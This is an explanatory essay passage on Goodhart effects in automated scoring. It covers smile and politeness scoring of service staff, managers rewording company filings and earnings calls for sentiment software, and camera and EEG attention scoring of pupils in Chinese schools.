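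Successful training also makes the score worse at telling staff apart. Suppose employees' usual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person's daily scores vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 5. Then 80% of the variance in one morning's scores reflects lasting differences between people. If training narrows those differences to a standard deviation of 3 points and the daily variation stays the same, the share falls to about 26%. An award for the morning's best smile would then depend largely on daily variation, such as how well each person had slept. This regressional effect gets stronger because AEON has achieved its aim of standardising smiles. It does no harm if the company only wants a reliable standard, but in that case it should stop giving awards based on small differences.

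Roux told The Verge that Burger King had asked franchisees and guests how to measure friendliness, and the chain trained Patty's software on phrases that they associated with good service. People may well have remembered "thank you" because attentive staff tend to say it. Once staff know that the software detects the phrase, inattentive staff can say it just as easily. An employee who tells a regular customer that it's good to see her again may gain nothing for it, and so has some reason to say "Welcome to Burger King" instead.

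Burger King could make this harder by also measuring tone of voice, which The Shortcut reports the company was working on. That would catch the bored "thank you", but it would also give staff a tone to imitate, and the software will misjudge some people with accents, colds or voices that normally sound bored.

Differences in how busy restaurants are can distort comparisons between them, as with the convenience stores where busy clerks were less friendly. A manager who compares politeness with speed, as Entrepreneur says managers can, may find that the fastest branches are the least polite. Staff at those branches may need coaching, or they may just have a long queue of cars to serve.

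### When a display is enough to please customers

Customers can benefit from a friendly display even when it is performed. If an employee says "thank you" only because Patty is listening, and the customer drives off happier, the display has both raised the score and served the goal behind it. Whether this happens depends on how friendly displays affect customers.

Tsai (2001), in *Determinants and consequences of employee displayed positive emotions*, studied 156 shoe stores in Taiwan. Pairs of observers secretly watched sales clerks serve customers and recorded whether each clerk greeted the customer, thanked her, smiled, made eye contact, asked her to wait while he fetched the shoes, and spoke in a lively, rhythmic tone. They included only customers who tried on shoes. The observers then followed these customers out of the shop and asked them to fill in a questionnaire, and 284 agreed.

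Customers whose clerks showed more of the six behaviours were more willing to return to the store and recommend it (correlation 0.23). Each extra behaviour was associated with a rise of 0.68 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation, on the measure of customers' reactions. By the formula used earlier for hiring, the reactions of customers served by clerks in the top 10% for displays would average about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. That is a modest but useful difference for a shop that depends on repeat customers.

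Displays had almost no relation to whether the customer bought shoes (a correlation of 0.03). Entrepreneur describes Burger King as betting that measured politeness will bring satisfaction and eventually sales. Tsai's results offer some support for a link between politeness and satisfaction, but none for an immediate effect on purchases. Customers who come back might buy more over time, but a questionnaire outside the shop could not measure that.

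When Tsai examined the behaviours separately, thanking and tone of voice accounted for the effect on customers, and smiling did not stand out. If the same is true elsewhere, Smile Scan measured one of the less useful displays, while Patty counts thanks, which are useful, but does not yet capture tone. The study covers one kind of shop in one country, so it would be rash to design a system around it, but it shows how a score can omit the part of a display that customers respond to.

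Tsai also asked clerks how they had felt over the past few days. Their answers had almost no correlation with their displays (0.01), though mood at the moment of serving might have mattered more. The displays were still somewhat predictive of how customers would react.

The study can't prove that friendliness caused the customers' goodwill. Tsai acknowledges that clerks may make more effort with customers who look serious about buying, in which case the customers would be causing the friendliness. The study found no link between friendliness and purchases, which is some evidence against this, because clerks who were good at spotting buyers should have been friendlier to the people who then bought. A pleasant customer might still make the clerk friendlier and also rate the shop more generously.

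The correlation might not hold once clerks are scored. The clerks did not know that anyone was watching that afternoon, although store staff told Tsai that mystery shoppers were common in the trade. A clerk who chooses to say "thank you" may add a glance and a pause that he leaves out when he says it because a headset is monitoring him.

### Authenticity and excess

Cheshin, Amit and van Kleef (2018), in *The interpersonal effects of emotion intensity in customer service*, tested how customers respond when employees display emotion too intensely. They argue that service norms call for positive, moderate emotions. Customers who see stronger emotion in a routine transaction may find it inappropriate or fake, trust the employee less and be less satisfied. They cite earlier work in which inauthentic happiness reduced trust in job applicants, so practising smiles for a hotel's video interview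 may backfire if the smiles seem fake.

They ran four experiments, each comparing mild with intense happiness and mild with intense sadness.

- **Video.** 500 Israeli adults watched a seller at a mobile-phone stall tell them whether a discount was still available.
- **Voice.** 306 Israeli adults heard a cinema employee recommend a film, always in the same words but in different tones.
- **Text in a laboratory.** 150 Dutch students read a video-shop assistant's reply. The intensely happy version called it "truly a HUGE pleasure" to offer the film.
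- **Text in the field.** 162 Dutch adults signed up for what they believed was a real film-recommendation service and received a DVD, with a message in one of the same styles.

Intense displays lowered trust and satisfaction with the service in all four experiments when happiness and sadness were taken together. The drop was large in the voice experiment, at 0.83 standard deviations for trust and 0.91 for satisfaction. The field experiment also measured whether people watched the film. Of the participants who answered a follow-up survey, 15 of 22 had watched it after a mildly happy message, against 5 of 18 after an intensely happy one. The sample is small, and people who ignored the survey may have behaved differently, but the gap is wide.

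Only the happiness results bear on smile scores. Intense happiness reduced trust and satisfaction in the voice and text experiments, but it had no statistically significant effect on either in the video experiment, where participants could see the seller's face. Weak acting doesn't explain this, because participants rated the intensely happy clips at about 5.5 out of 7 for intensity and the mildly happy ones at about 2.3. The gap between the two kinds of sad clip was much narrower, yet intense sadness still put participants off. The same seller appeared in every clip, so a different face might have produced a different result.

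Cheshin and colleagues also describe a field study of real service encounters, in which Barger and Grandey found that broader smiles went with higher customer satisfaction. Broader smiles went with better customer moods too, but the moods did not explain the satisfaction. Cheshin and colleagues take this to mean that customers judge the person serving them instead of simply catching a good mood.

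Such judgements could make authenticity important, but its importance seems to vary. Cheshin and colleagues asked participants whether the displayed emotions seemed genuine or fake, using some questions adapted from a 2005 study by Grandey and colleagues. In the video experiment, perceived authenticity accounted for more of the fall in trust than perceived appropriateness did. In the voice experiment, appropriateness accounted for most of the fall, and intense displays sounded only slightly less authentic than mild ones. Listeners can apparently believe that a cinema employee is thrilled about *Woman in Gold* and still find the display inappropriate.

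If an employer rewards ever stronger displays, this research predicts an extremal effect. A made-up curve shows the size of the possible mistake. Let d be the strength of the display on a scale from 0 to 100, and S the customer's satisfaction:

S = d − d²/140

Satisfaction (S) rises to 35 at d = 70, then falls to 28.6 at the maximum display of 100, the same as at 40. A manager who had only seen displays between 20 and 50 could draw a straight line through the results at those two points and predict satisfaction of about 57 at the maximum, twice the true figure.

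It is unclear whether any of the three systems pushes staff that far. A Smile Scan score of 100 might correspond to a smile that passengers find normal, and the video result and the field study give little reason to expect harm from a big smile. The risk looks more serious for AEON's voice scores, if staff learn to greet shoppers with exaggerated enthusiasm, and for any future version of Patty that rates tone. Counting words could also lead staff to overuse them, and a customer who hears "thank you" five times while ordering one coffee may find it strange.

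### What the scores ask of staff

People quoted in The Star objected to AEON's system for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. One described being forced to smile to a standard as another form of customer harassment, a serious issue in Japan. Almost half of the 30,000 workers who answered a survey by the union UA Zensen that year had experienced harassment by customers. Another person said that people express affection differently, and that using a machine to standardise them was cold and silly. The Star does not establish that these people had used Mr Smile, so their comments are evidence of how people react to the idea, not of how the system affects staff. The same is true of the social media critics in Fox News's report, who worried that Patty would flag someone on a bad day for forgetting a single word.

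The three designs would put this pressure on staff at different times. Smile Scan and Mr Smile have staff perform at the start of the day, with no customer present. Patty's score depends on live conversations, including those with rude customers. An employee who stops saying "please" to a man who is swearing at her could lose points for something a sensible manager would excuse. To protect her score, she would have to stay courteous, and the manager looking at the figures might never learn that anything was wrong. If Burger King wants to support its staff, as its statement says, it would need to exclude such conversations before counting the words.

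Employers can also try to improve service without asking staff for more displays of friendliness. The Star describes a supermarket in Fukuoka that opened an extra-slow checkout, where elderly and disabled customers could take up to 20 minutes without feeling hurried. Fewer customers passed through it, yet sales rose by 10%, according to Asahi TV. Sales may have risen for other reasons, but the change gave customers and staff more time and did not require scoring staff on their smiles.

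## Company reports written for sentiment software

Some investors use software that counts gloomy words in company reports. American public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a fund that hopes to trade within minutes of a filing has little time to read it. Its software can compute a sentiment score from the text instead. The fund wants to learn how well the company is likely to do, and it is measuring the managers who write the report.

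Some managers write and speak with this software in mind. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites the case of Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, who was coached to avoid words that algorithms might pick up and that might move his company's share price. The packaging company Smurfit Kappa reviewed its reports, news releases and call transcripts, found that outsiders had responded to its talk of reducing debt but not to its talk of acquisitions, and revised its corporate literature. The Wall Street Journal (2019) described it as one of a growing number of companies that use outside assessments to adjust their wording, partly for machine-learning tools.

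Such stories don't show how common the practice is or how much it changes the scores. Cao and his co-authors looked for evidence of the practice in 359,819 filings from 2003 to 2016.

### How a word list scores a report

The simplest kind of sentiment score needs only a list of negative words and some counting:

score = 100 × negative words / all words

A higher score means a gloomier report. The study leaves positive words out, because earlier research had found them less informative.

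A sentiment score depends heavily on which words the software counts as negative. Researchers had long used a list from Harvard's general psychological dictionary. In 2011 two finance scholars, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a list made for financial documents. They had found that almost three-quarters of the words on Harvard's negative list, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. Their list became the leading one for software that scores financial texts. In an average filing, 1.63% of the words are negative by their list and about 4% by Harvard's.

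Suppose a manager drafts this sentence:

"Sales declined by 8%, and we terminated two supply contracts."

It has ten words, counting "8%" as one. "Declined" and "terminated" are both on the Loughran-McDonald list, so the sentence scores 20. The manager then changes it:

"Sales were 8% lower, and we ended two supply contracts."

This sentence also has ten words, but it scores 0. A person learns the same facts about the company from either sentence. The manager has lowered the score without changing the company's prospects, which makes this a causal Goodhart effect.

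A 50,000-word report with an average score contains about 815 negative words, and removing two would lower the score by only 0.004 percentage points. To improve its score noticeably, a company would have to write the whole report with the list of negative words in mind.

### Which companies does software read?

To find out whether companies do this, Cao and colleagues estimated whose reports software reads most. They used a log of downloads from the SEC's website, which the agency published until mid-2017, and counted machine downloads in the first week after each filing. They treated a download as a machine's if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. A company's expected machine readership was the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads its filings had received over the previous four quarters.

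Machine downloads of company reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads grew from 39% to 78%. When the researchers matched the busiest IP addresses to investment firms, two quantitative hedge funds, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, had the most downloads, with more than half a million each.

Not all machine downloads are made for investors, though. The 20 firms at the top of that list made about 2.5 million from 2004 to 2016, a tiny share of the total. Some of the rest may come from data vendors who supply investors, and some from academics or search engines. The speed of trading is better evidence that investors' software was reading the filings. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade that would prove profitable within 15 minutes of the filing came 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

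Companies could also estimate how many machine readers they had from the SEC's download logs, which were released after a delay of about six months. The researchers found similar results when they used older download figures to allow for this delay. Investor-relations staff would have known which funds held the company's shares.

Some of the changes companies made for machine readers were harmless. Companies that expected more machine downloads filed reports that software could parse more easily. In an April 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues contrast a 2005 report from the restaurant chain Applebee's, whose first table has no tags, with a 2012 report from Bank of Hawaii that tags its tables, rows and cells. Better tagging removes errors from investors' reading of a report without making the company look better than it is.

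### Before and after the 2011 list

The publication of the Loughran-McDonald list allowed a sharper test. If managers write for software, companies with many machine readers should start avoiding the words on the list once it is available, and companies with few should have less reason to. Cao and colleagues compared filings up to 2010 with filings from 2012 onwards, leaving out 2011 itself. In simplified form, they estimated

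score = β₁ × (downloads × after) + β₂ × downloads + controls

where "downloads" is expected machine readership and "after" is 1 from 2012 and 0 up to 2010. β₂ gives the relation between machine readers and negative words before the list came out, and β₁ gives the change in that relation afterwards. The controls include downloads by people, company size, profitability, debt, sales growth and share returns, along with effects for each year and for each company or industry.

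The Harvard list serves as a comparison. If a company uses fewer negative words because its business has improved and it has less bad news to report, the decline should appear in words from both lists, whereas writing for the new software should mainly reduce words from the new list.

The next table converts the study's estimates into words per 10,000. It includes four more word lists that Loughran and McDonald published, because they had found that investors also responded less well to reports that used more of those words.

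| Word list | Average per 10,000 words | Change after 2011 with machine downloads one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald negative | 163 | 9 to 11 fewer |
| Harvard negative | 404 | 2 to 5 more |
| Litigation ("claimant", "tort") | 97 | 10 fewer |
| Uncertainty ("approximate", "contingency") | 143 | 3 to 4 fewer |
| Weak modal ("possibly", "could") | 52 | 5 to 6 fewer |
| Strong modal ("always", "must") | 30 | about 1 fewer |

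Only the Harvard count did not fall. The lower of its two estimates is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the higher one, which compares each company with itself, is statistically significant. This would fit managers replacing words on the new list with synonyms from the old one.

The use of hedges such as "possibly" and "could" fell by a larger proportion than the use of negative words. This may matter to human readers too. They lose no information when "declined" is replaced with "lower", but they lose a useful warning when a product that "could" launch in May in the manager's first draft "will" launch in May in the version investors read.

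One standard deviation in these estimates means nearly six times as many machine downloads, and much of that spread comes from the growth in downloads between 2003 and 2016. In the April 2022 draft, the year and a company's characteristics together explain about 92% of the variation. Among similar companies in the same year, a standard deviation would be closer to 1.6 times as many downloads, which goes with only two or three fewer negative words per 10,000. The study is therefore good evidence that companies responded, but the response was modest.

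Among the words on the new list but not on Harvard's, "restatement", "declined", "misstatement", "closure" and "late" had some of the largest proportional falls in use. The ten words that fell most dropped by 10% to 35% from 2004–2010 to 2012–2016. These figures also include companies with few machine readers, so software may explain only part of the fall.

### Other explanations for the fall

The financial crisis could also explain the result. It filled the earlier reports with bad news, and the recovery might have removed words such as "restructuring" and "closure" from the later ones even if no company was writing for software. The year effects remove whatever the recovery did to all companies alike. The recovery could still distort the result if companies whose reports were heavily downloaded recovered faster, and financial words might respond to a recovery more than the general words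 in Harvard's list. Cao and colleagues therefore added controls for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the result held.

The gap between the two lists' counts moved similarly in the top and bottom thirds of filings by machine downloads before 2011 and diverged afterwards, which suggests that heavily downloaded companies were not just drifting towards milder language anyway. However, in the comparison of each company with itself, heavily downloaded companies already used slightly fewer of the new list's words before 2011, though the estimated relation was less than half as strong as the change that followed.

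Loughran and McDonald's paper had been available online since 2009, so some companies may have adapted during what the study treats as the "before" period, which would make the estimated change too small. Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC also phased in rules that required companies to supply financial statements in a machine-readable format. These rules might have made managers more aware of software, but they gave them no reason to avoid Loughran and McDonald's words in particular.

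Managers may have been writing with human readers in mind, which is harder to rule out. Heavily downloaded companies tend to be large, and large companies can afford advisers who keep up with finance research. An adviser might recommend avoiding the list's words because analysts dislike them. Controlling for downloads by people helps with this objection but can't settle it, because an analyst may read a report that a data vendor's robot downloaded. Even if managers were writing for analysts, publishing the metric would have changed how companies wrote.

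### Who had most to gain

Companies wanted high share prices and cheap capital long before software counted the words in their reports, and investors did not offer them a reward for a low count. Loughran and McDonald's word list only gave companies a new way to pursue goals they already had, so in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is adversarial misalignment rather than a cobra effect.

If this is right, companies with more to gain from a good impression should have responded more, and those with more to lose from a misleading one should have responded less. Cao and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing the top quarter of companies with the rest. Their measure was the Loughran-McDonald count minus the Harvard count. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, this difference was lower by 18 words per 10,000 at the companies whose outside financing was growing most,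 and by 13 at other companies. It was lower by 10 in the industries most exposed to lawsuits, and by 16 in other industries.

Both results are in the expected direction, but the evidence about financing is weak. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups responded alike, was .071 in a one-sided test, which counts differences in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about .14. For lawsuits, the corresponding p-values are .027 and about .05.

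The threat of a lawsuit may restrain the worst rewording. A company can fairly safely call a decline "lower sales", but if it corrects false accounts without using the word "restatement", it risks trouble with a court as well as its investors.

### Did the score stop working?

Investors care about the missing words only if the score has become worse at predicting something. Cao and his co-authors report in a footnote that Loughran-McDonald scores predicted share returns less well after 2011. They consider this consistent with "cheap talk", language that conveys little because the speaker loses nothing by using it. They also give a rival explanation, that once researchers publish a way to predict returns from public information, traders start using it, prices adjust sooner, and the profit tends to shrink. That would happen even if managers kept writing as before.

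Share returns can't distinguish between these explanations, because returns depend on what other investors already know. A better test would be whether the score had become worse at predicting lower earnings or lawsuits, especially at companies with many machine readers. If it still predicted them as well as before, traders had probably eliminated the profit by competing to trade on the score. If its predictions had become worse, managers' rewording would be the more likely cause.

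The response seems too small to have ruined the score. If every company removed the same number of negative words, their ranking would not change, so the harm comes from differences between companies. Scores vary across filings with a standard deviation of about 60 negative words per 10,000. If rewording added differences of 11 words, unrelated to the companies' prospects, a correlation of 0.30 between the score and later performance would fall only to about 0.295.

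That calculation could understate the effect of rewording for two reasons. First, the study estimates only the rewording associated with machine readership, and some companies may reword far more than others with just as many machine readers. Second, rewording may be most common among companies with the worst news, which would hide the differences investors want to see and lower the correlation further.

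### Software that reads whole sentences

Swapping synonyms should work less well against software that accounts for context. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that processes the words of a sentence in relation to one another. A classifier built on it would probably rate both versions of the sentence about falling sales as negative. The published version of the study, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), uses BERT's release as a second event.

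The SEC's download logs had ended by then, so the researchers used two other measures of machine readership: the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and the supply of IT graduates in the states where its investors had their headquarters. The June 2022 draft tests the section of the annual report where managers discuss the company's results. After 2018, companies that scored higher on either measure reduced their share of negative sentences more than others did.

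This test adds support from a different kind of score, but it is weaker than the first. Its data end in 2019 and leave out 2018, so the "after" period is a single year. It has no equivalent of the Harvard list to show whether the companies simply had less bad news. The classifier, a version of BERT trained on financial texts, dates from 2020, so managers could not have tested their 2019 drafts with it. They may have written more positively in general, or used other software.

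A manager can still improve a sentence-based score without improving the business. If 30 of a section's 200 sentences are negative, the section scores 15%. Adding 50 neutral sentences lowers the score to 12% without removing any bad news. Annual reports grew about fivefold between 2005 and 2017, so extra text would hardly have looked unusual.

The study can't show how companies write for the general-purpose language models that investors have adopted since 2019. These models interpret text better, but a company can also use them to check its drafts. Cao and colleagues mention reports of investor-relations departments testing drafts on algorithmic systems. Suppose a company writes 20 versions of a paragraph, all with the same facts, and keeps the one that scores best. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner will average about 1.87 standard deviations above a typical version. Because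 the facts are the same in every version, the company has selected for error in the score, as the applicant who recorded 20 videos did. It can do this without knowing how the software works.

### Voices on earnings calls

Companies also hold conference calls to discuss their earnings, and software can score the managers' voices. Cao and colleagues analysed recordings of 43,462 calls by 3,290 companies between 2010 and 2016. They used pyAudioAnalysis, a free software package, to rate valence (how positive a voice sounds) and arousal (how excited it sounds), each on a scale from −1 to 1.

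Managers' voices scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on valence at companies with machine downloads one standard deviation higher. The relation with arousal was much weaker. Because better results could make managers sound happier, the researchers controlled for how far earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts, and the relation with valence barely changed.

The voice study is much weaker evidence that managers were responding to software. It has no event like the publication of the word list and no comparison score like Harvard's. It also depends on the assumption that investors who download a company's filings by machine analyze its calls with software.

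It is also unclear what voice software measures. Ewertz, Knickrehm and colleagues (2025), in *Listen Closely*, tested models that had learned vocal tone from recordings of actors. The models were almost perfect on such recordings but did no better than chance on executives' speech in real conference calls. A finance chief reading out quarterly figures may reveal much less emotion than an actor who wants the audience to hear it.

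If pyAudioAnalysis has the same weakness, it is unclear what the managers with high valence scores were doing. Random error would be unlikely to produce such a clear relation with machine downloads across so many calls, so the software was presumably detecting some real difference in sound, though not necessarily emotion. A coached manager might vary her pitch more, or a company that attracts more sophisticated investors might also buy a better microphone.

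Managers are very unlikely to have practised against this package for most of the period, because the recordings begin in 2010 and its developer described it in 2015. Investors had been interested in commercial voice analysis since about 2008, but a manager would not usually know which product a fund was using. She more likely just tried to sound upbeat. That could still have been worthwhile, since earlier research had found that analysts took managers' vocal emotions into account when they recommended shares.

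Managers could find conflicting advice. The CFO's *Are bots listening to your earnings calls?* (2019) told finance chiefs that signs of hidden sentiment include exuberant words, indirect answers and a lack of fillers and qualifying statements. A finance chief who removed every "possibly" to improve a score based on the Loughran-McDonald list might therefore be rated as evasive by another program. Managers who don't know which score matters have less to gain from perfecting any one of them.

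As software gets better at analyzing voices, executives may have more reason to manage how they sound. Ewertz and colleagues built FinVoc2Vec, a model that adapts to recordings of conference calls. It classified executives' tone significantly better than chance, and its scores were associated with companies' later performance, while the earlier models' scores were largely unrelated to performance. *Fear Cautions, Anger Commands* (2025) found that fear in the voices of managers at large American companies in the S&P 500 predicted later underperformance, especially when the earnings news was good, and that anger predicted growth.

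That study treats these vocal cues as involuntary, which is why they can reveal things the manager has not said. Coaching could weaken them. A manager who learned to hide her fear would remove a useful warning to investors. If she learned to always sound pleasant, she might also stop showing the anger that the study linked to rising share prices.

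## Pupils scored on attention

In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, in eastern China, began using cameras to score how attentive its pupils looked. Later that year a primary school in Jinhua, in the same province, began trying headbands that scored attention from electrical signals in the brain. Both scores are engagement indices, and both schools hoped that pupils would learn more. That would work only if a high score meant that a pupil was paying attention, and if paying attention led to learning.

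### The cameras at Hangzhou No. 11

The Hangzhou system came from Hikvision, the world's largest maker of video surveillance equipment. The human-rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2021) describes it in a critical report on emotion recognition in China. Three cameras at the front of the classroom scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. The software sorted the images into seven expressions, such as happy, angry and neutral, and six behaviours: reading, writing, listening, standing, raising a hand and lying on the desk. It then gave each pupil a grade of A, B or C.

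The whole class could see these scores on a wall screen, according to Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019). A screen in the hallway showed each class's overall attention level so that the school could rank the classes. Twenty minutes into a lesson, the teacher's display named the inattentive pupils for three minutes. The vice-principal, Zhang Guanchao, said that the system analysed only groups, which is hard to reconcile with a letter score for each pupil.

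It is unclear how much the expressions counted. The Los Angeles Times' *At this Chinese school, Big Brother was watching students* describes a running score based on them, which prompted teachers to talk to pupils who seemed disengaged or moody. The school told reporters that the only behaviour it treated as negative was resting one's head on the desk, and that pupils who did this often enough got a C. If so, the grade mostly measured posture, and a pupil who sat upright without paying attention would not be marked down. One who slept on his desk for five minutes would be recorded with his head down in about ten of the 80 scans.

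The cameras appeared in classrooms in March 2018. They monitored only tenth-graders, in two classes according to the school. The school suspended them after about two months because parents complained about privacy. Zhang hoped to bring them back that September. By spring 2019 he was saying that the system no longer assessed expressions but still marked pupils down for lying on their desks. Press accounts differ on whether the school later removed it altogether.

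### Looking straight ahead

Several pupils said they or their classmates had changed their behaviour for the cameras. Some told the Los Angeles Times that the trick was to look straight ahead, no matter how tired they were or how boring the lecture was. "Some students pretend to be very focused," said Chu Haotian, who was 17. His classmate Zhu Juntao pushed up the corners of his mouth with two fingers to show how to hide anger. A pupil who spoke to Sixth Tone said he and his classmates did not dare to nap or even yawn, concentrated on staying awake until the bell, and then slept on their desks through the break.

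These are anecdotes from a handful of teenagers, and reporters may have sought out those with complaints. ARTICLE 19's report takes most of its pupils' accounts from the press, so it adds few independent ones. But the pupils describe specific tactics that would plausibly work. Sixth Tone's reporter had a similar experience in another company's showroom, where a shop camera rated her as an angry 40-year-old. When she smiled more broadly, at a sales manager's suggestion, it rated her as happy and 25, her real age.

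This is an adversarial effect, and the relation between score and attention breaks causally because the pupil produces the display without the attention. Pupils faked attention before schools had cameras, but the system observed them more regularly, and faking attention for it was easier than for a teacher who might ask a question.

Some of the change may have been real, since a pupil who stays awake can at least hear the lesson, but the scores alone can't show how much. Suppose 70% of a class is paying attention at any moment, and that attentive pupils face the front 90% of the time and inattentive ones 30%. A camera that counts faces turned to the front will give the class 72%. If inattentive pupils learn to face the front 80% of the time, the score rises to 87% although nobody is paying more attention. The score would also rise to 87% if nobody pretended and 95% of the class was paying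 attention.

ARTICLE 19 reports that Zhang saw it as a success that pupils were adapting their behaviour to the system. To find out whether they were also paying more attention, the school could have stopped lessons at random moments and asked pupils, anonymously, what they had just been thinking about. It could also have given them a short test on the last ten minutes of the lesson.

Pupils can't perform for a score that they don't know about. At Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing, a Hanwang camera photographed classes once a second, and the software produced weekly behaviour scores for teachers. The school had not told the pupils. Sixth Tone's reporter looked through the back window of a biology class and saw three of about 30 pupils napping behind stacks of books. The difference from Hangzhou is in the expected direction, but one visit to one class is a weak basis for comparison.

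*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests secrecy as a defence against gaming, but here it meant scoring children without their consent. The secrecy was also easily broken. One pupil had worked out the camera's purpose from a photo he found online, and he told a group of classmates during the reporter's visit.

A Hanwang technician boasted to Sixth Tone that his system took 2,400 readings in a lesson, compared with 80 for Hikvision's. More readings reduce sampling error. If a pupil has his head down for 10% of a lesson, an estimate from 80 independent readings would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and one from 2,400 by about 0.6. But neither system would detect that a pupil who stared at the blackboard throughout was thinking about something else.

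Zhang Haopeng, who manages Hanwang's education business, argued that nobody can pretend to listen for eight hours a day, and that the pretence might eventually become a real habit. That may be true for some pupils, but the ones in Hangzhou who slept through their breaks seem more likely to have been worn out than to have formed the habit.

### A brain-signal index from aviation research

A pupil can easily turn his face to the front, but his brain signals might seem harder to fake. Electroencephalography, or EEG, records them through electrodes on the head. Researchers divide the signal into frequency bands, including theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30), and measure the power, or strength, of each. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, tested a simple index:

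engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

They wanted to know whether designs for automated flight decks suited the people who would use them. An operator who only watches a machine do a task may become less involved in it. Their system therefore read the operator's EEG and adjusted how much of the task he did by hand.

They compared four candidate indices and three control versions by running this loop with negative and positive feedback. Under negative feedback, a fall in the index gave the operator more to do, which should raise the index and keep the loop stable. Under positive feedback, the system reinforced each change, which should make the loop unstable. A number unrelated to engagement would show neither pattern clearly. Of the four candidates, the ratio above best reflected engagement in the task.

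The index was thus built to detect whether an adult was involved in a task that the experimenters had set. The formula does not identify the task, so in a classroom it could also register a pupil's involvement in something else, such as a comic under the desk. Even a pupil who is engaged with the lesson may not understand it.

The ratio can also move for reasons unrelated to engagement. A pupil with beta power of 6, alpha of 8 and theta of 4, in arbitrary units, has an index of 0.5. If he tenses his forehead, electrical activity from the muscles can leak into the beta band, and a beta reading of 9 would raise the index to 0.75. Alpha usually weakens when people open their eyes, and a fall from 8 to 4 would also raise the index to 0.75. In The Wall Street Journal's *How China Is Using Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms*, the neuroscientist Theodore Zanto warns that fidgeting, itching or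 a badly placed electrode can affect the signal.

### The headbands in Jinhua

The headbands came from BrainCo, an American start-up with a Chinese arm. They had one electrode on the forehead and two behind the ears, and an algorithm turned the signals into an attention score. The press accounts do not give a formula for the score, so BrainCo may not have used the 1995 ratio.

*China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms* (Wang, Shen and Tai, 2019) describes how lessons began at Jinhua Xiaoshun Primary School. After two minutes of meditation, pupils raced simulated rockets on a screen at the front of the room. The higher a pupil's attention score, the higher their rocket flew. Pupils then kept their headbands on for the lesson, and the software sent the teacher live alerts and an analysis at the end.

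BrainCo disputed parts of this after the report caused an outcry in China. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels* gives the company's reply and an education official's account. The Irish Times' *Chinese primary school halts trial of device that monitors pupils’ brainwaves* adds a teacher's account.

| | The Wall Street Journal's reporters | BrainCo | The official or the teacher |
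|---|---|---|---|
| How often pupils wore them | Many began their lessons with them | Once or twice a week, for up to 30 minutes | Once a week |
| What teachers saw | Each pupil's attention level | The class average only | Data from the headbands, level of detail unclear |
| What parents saw | Reports in a chat group, with scores for every ten minutes | Nothing | Some of the data |

The Journal's version of who saw the scores is more convincing. A race between rockets makes no sense without individual scores, and Rappler reports that the product's dashboard named the three most attentive pupils at the end of a class. The headbands also had a light on the front, which glowed blue for relaxed, yellow for focused and red for very focused, according to Abacus' *Can brainwave monitoring headbands help students focus*. BrainCo may be right that pupils wore the headbands only occasionally, since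 the official said the school had just 50.

Education officials ordered the school to stop the trial at the end of October 2019, about a year after it began. The Irish Times carried a Guardian report in which a company spokesman said this was the only school in China using the headbands. But The China Project's *Chinese parents want students to wear dystopian brainwave-detecting headbands* (2019) had described photographs of pupils wearing them in class at a primary school in Hangzhou that April.

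### Louder answers and better grades

Pupils in Jinhua had reasons to want a high score. One sixth-grader told Wang and colleagues that his parents rolled their eyes at low concentration levels or made him face the wall and reflect on his mistakes. A fifth-grader whom the Journal's video team caught dozing in class said his parents punished him for low scores. His case suggests that a tired child can't always produce the required signal, even under threat of punishment.

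None of the pupils in these reports described faking a brain signal, but they could have learned from the rocket race to raise their scores without intending to cheat. A child who sees his rocket climb when he frowns or holds his breath may do it again, whether or not it helps him concentrate. BrainCo said that the product was for training concentration, not monitoring it. When children train with a live score, the measuring system influences the behaviour it measures, and the training serves its purpose only if what they learn carries over to lessons without headbands.

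Zhang Yiwei, a language teacher at the school, believed that the headbands worked. She said that pupils felt monitored and answered much more loudly, and that after half a semester her class had climbed two places in the test rankings for its year. The louder answers show that pupils changed their behaviour, but loudness is also only an outward sign, and test results are closer to the goal of learning. But if the year had six classes ranked at random each time, a given class would climb at least two places 28% of the time. Real rankings are steadier than that, but her class might also have improved because of her teaching or because the pupils knew that visitors were interested in them.

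The sixth-grader whose parents made him face the wall also said his grades had improved. Neither account shows how much was due to the headband and how much to the attention surrounding it, because there was no similar class that wore no headbands or wore them switched off.

Companies selling these systems have had to allow for pupils whose attention and results don't match. ARTICLE 19 describes software from Taigusys Computing that combines expressions and behaviour with grades to sort pupils into types. A pupil who listens attentively but gets bad grades is the "falsely earnest type", while a top student may show "unfocused listening" and good grades. The first label implies that the pupil is pretending, but he may be listening hard to a lesson he doesn't understand. Mike Sharples, a professor quoted by Pells in *Wearable brain monitor promises to aid distracted students*, says that detecting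 inattention does not explain why a pupil has drifted off or how to help him learn.

### Lessons changed to raise the score

Teachers can also raise an attention score by changing the lesson, which may be what a school wants. If half the class stops paying attention during an explanation, a clearer one could improve both attention and learning. The causal Goodhart effect occurs when the teacher makes a change that raises only the score. IEEE Spectrum's *AI tracks emotions in the classroom* describes a hypothetical professor who learns from such software that students lost interest when he went off on a tangent, and resolves to stop doing so. His students may learn more as a result. But if they had lost interest during a difficult proof, dropping it would also improve the score, and they would not learn the proof.

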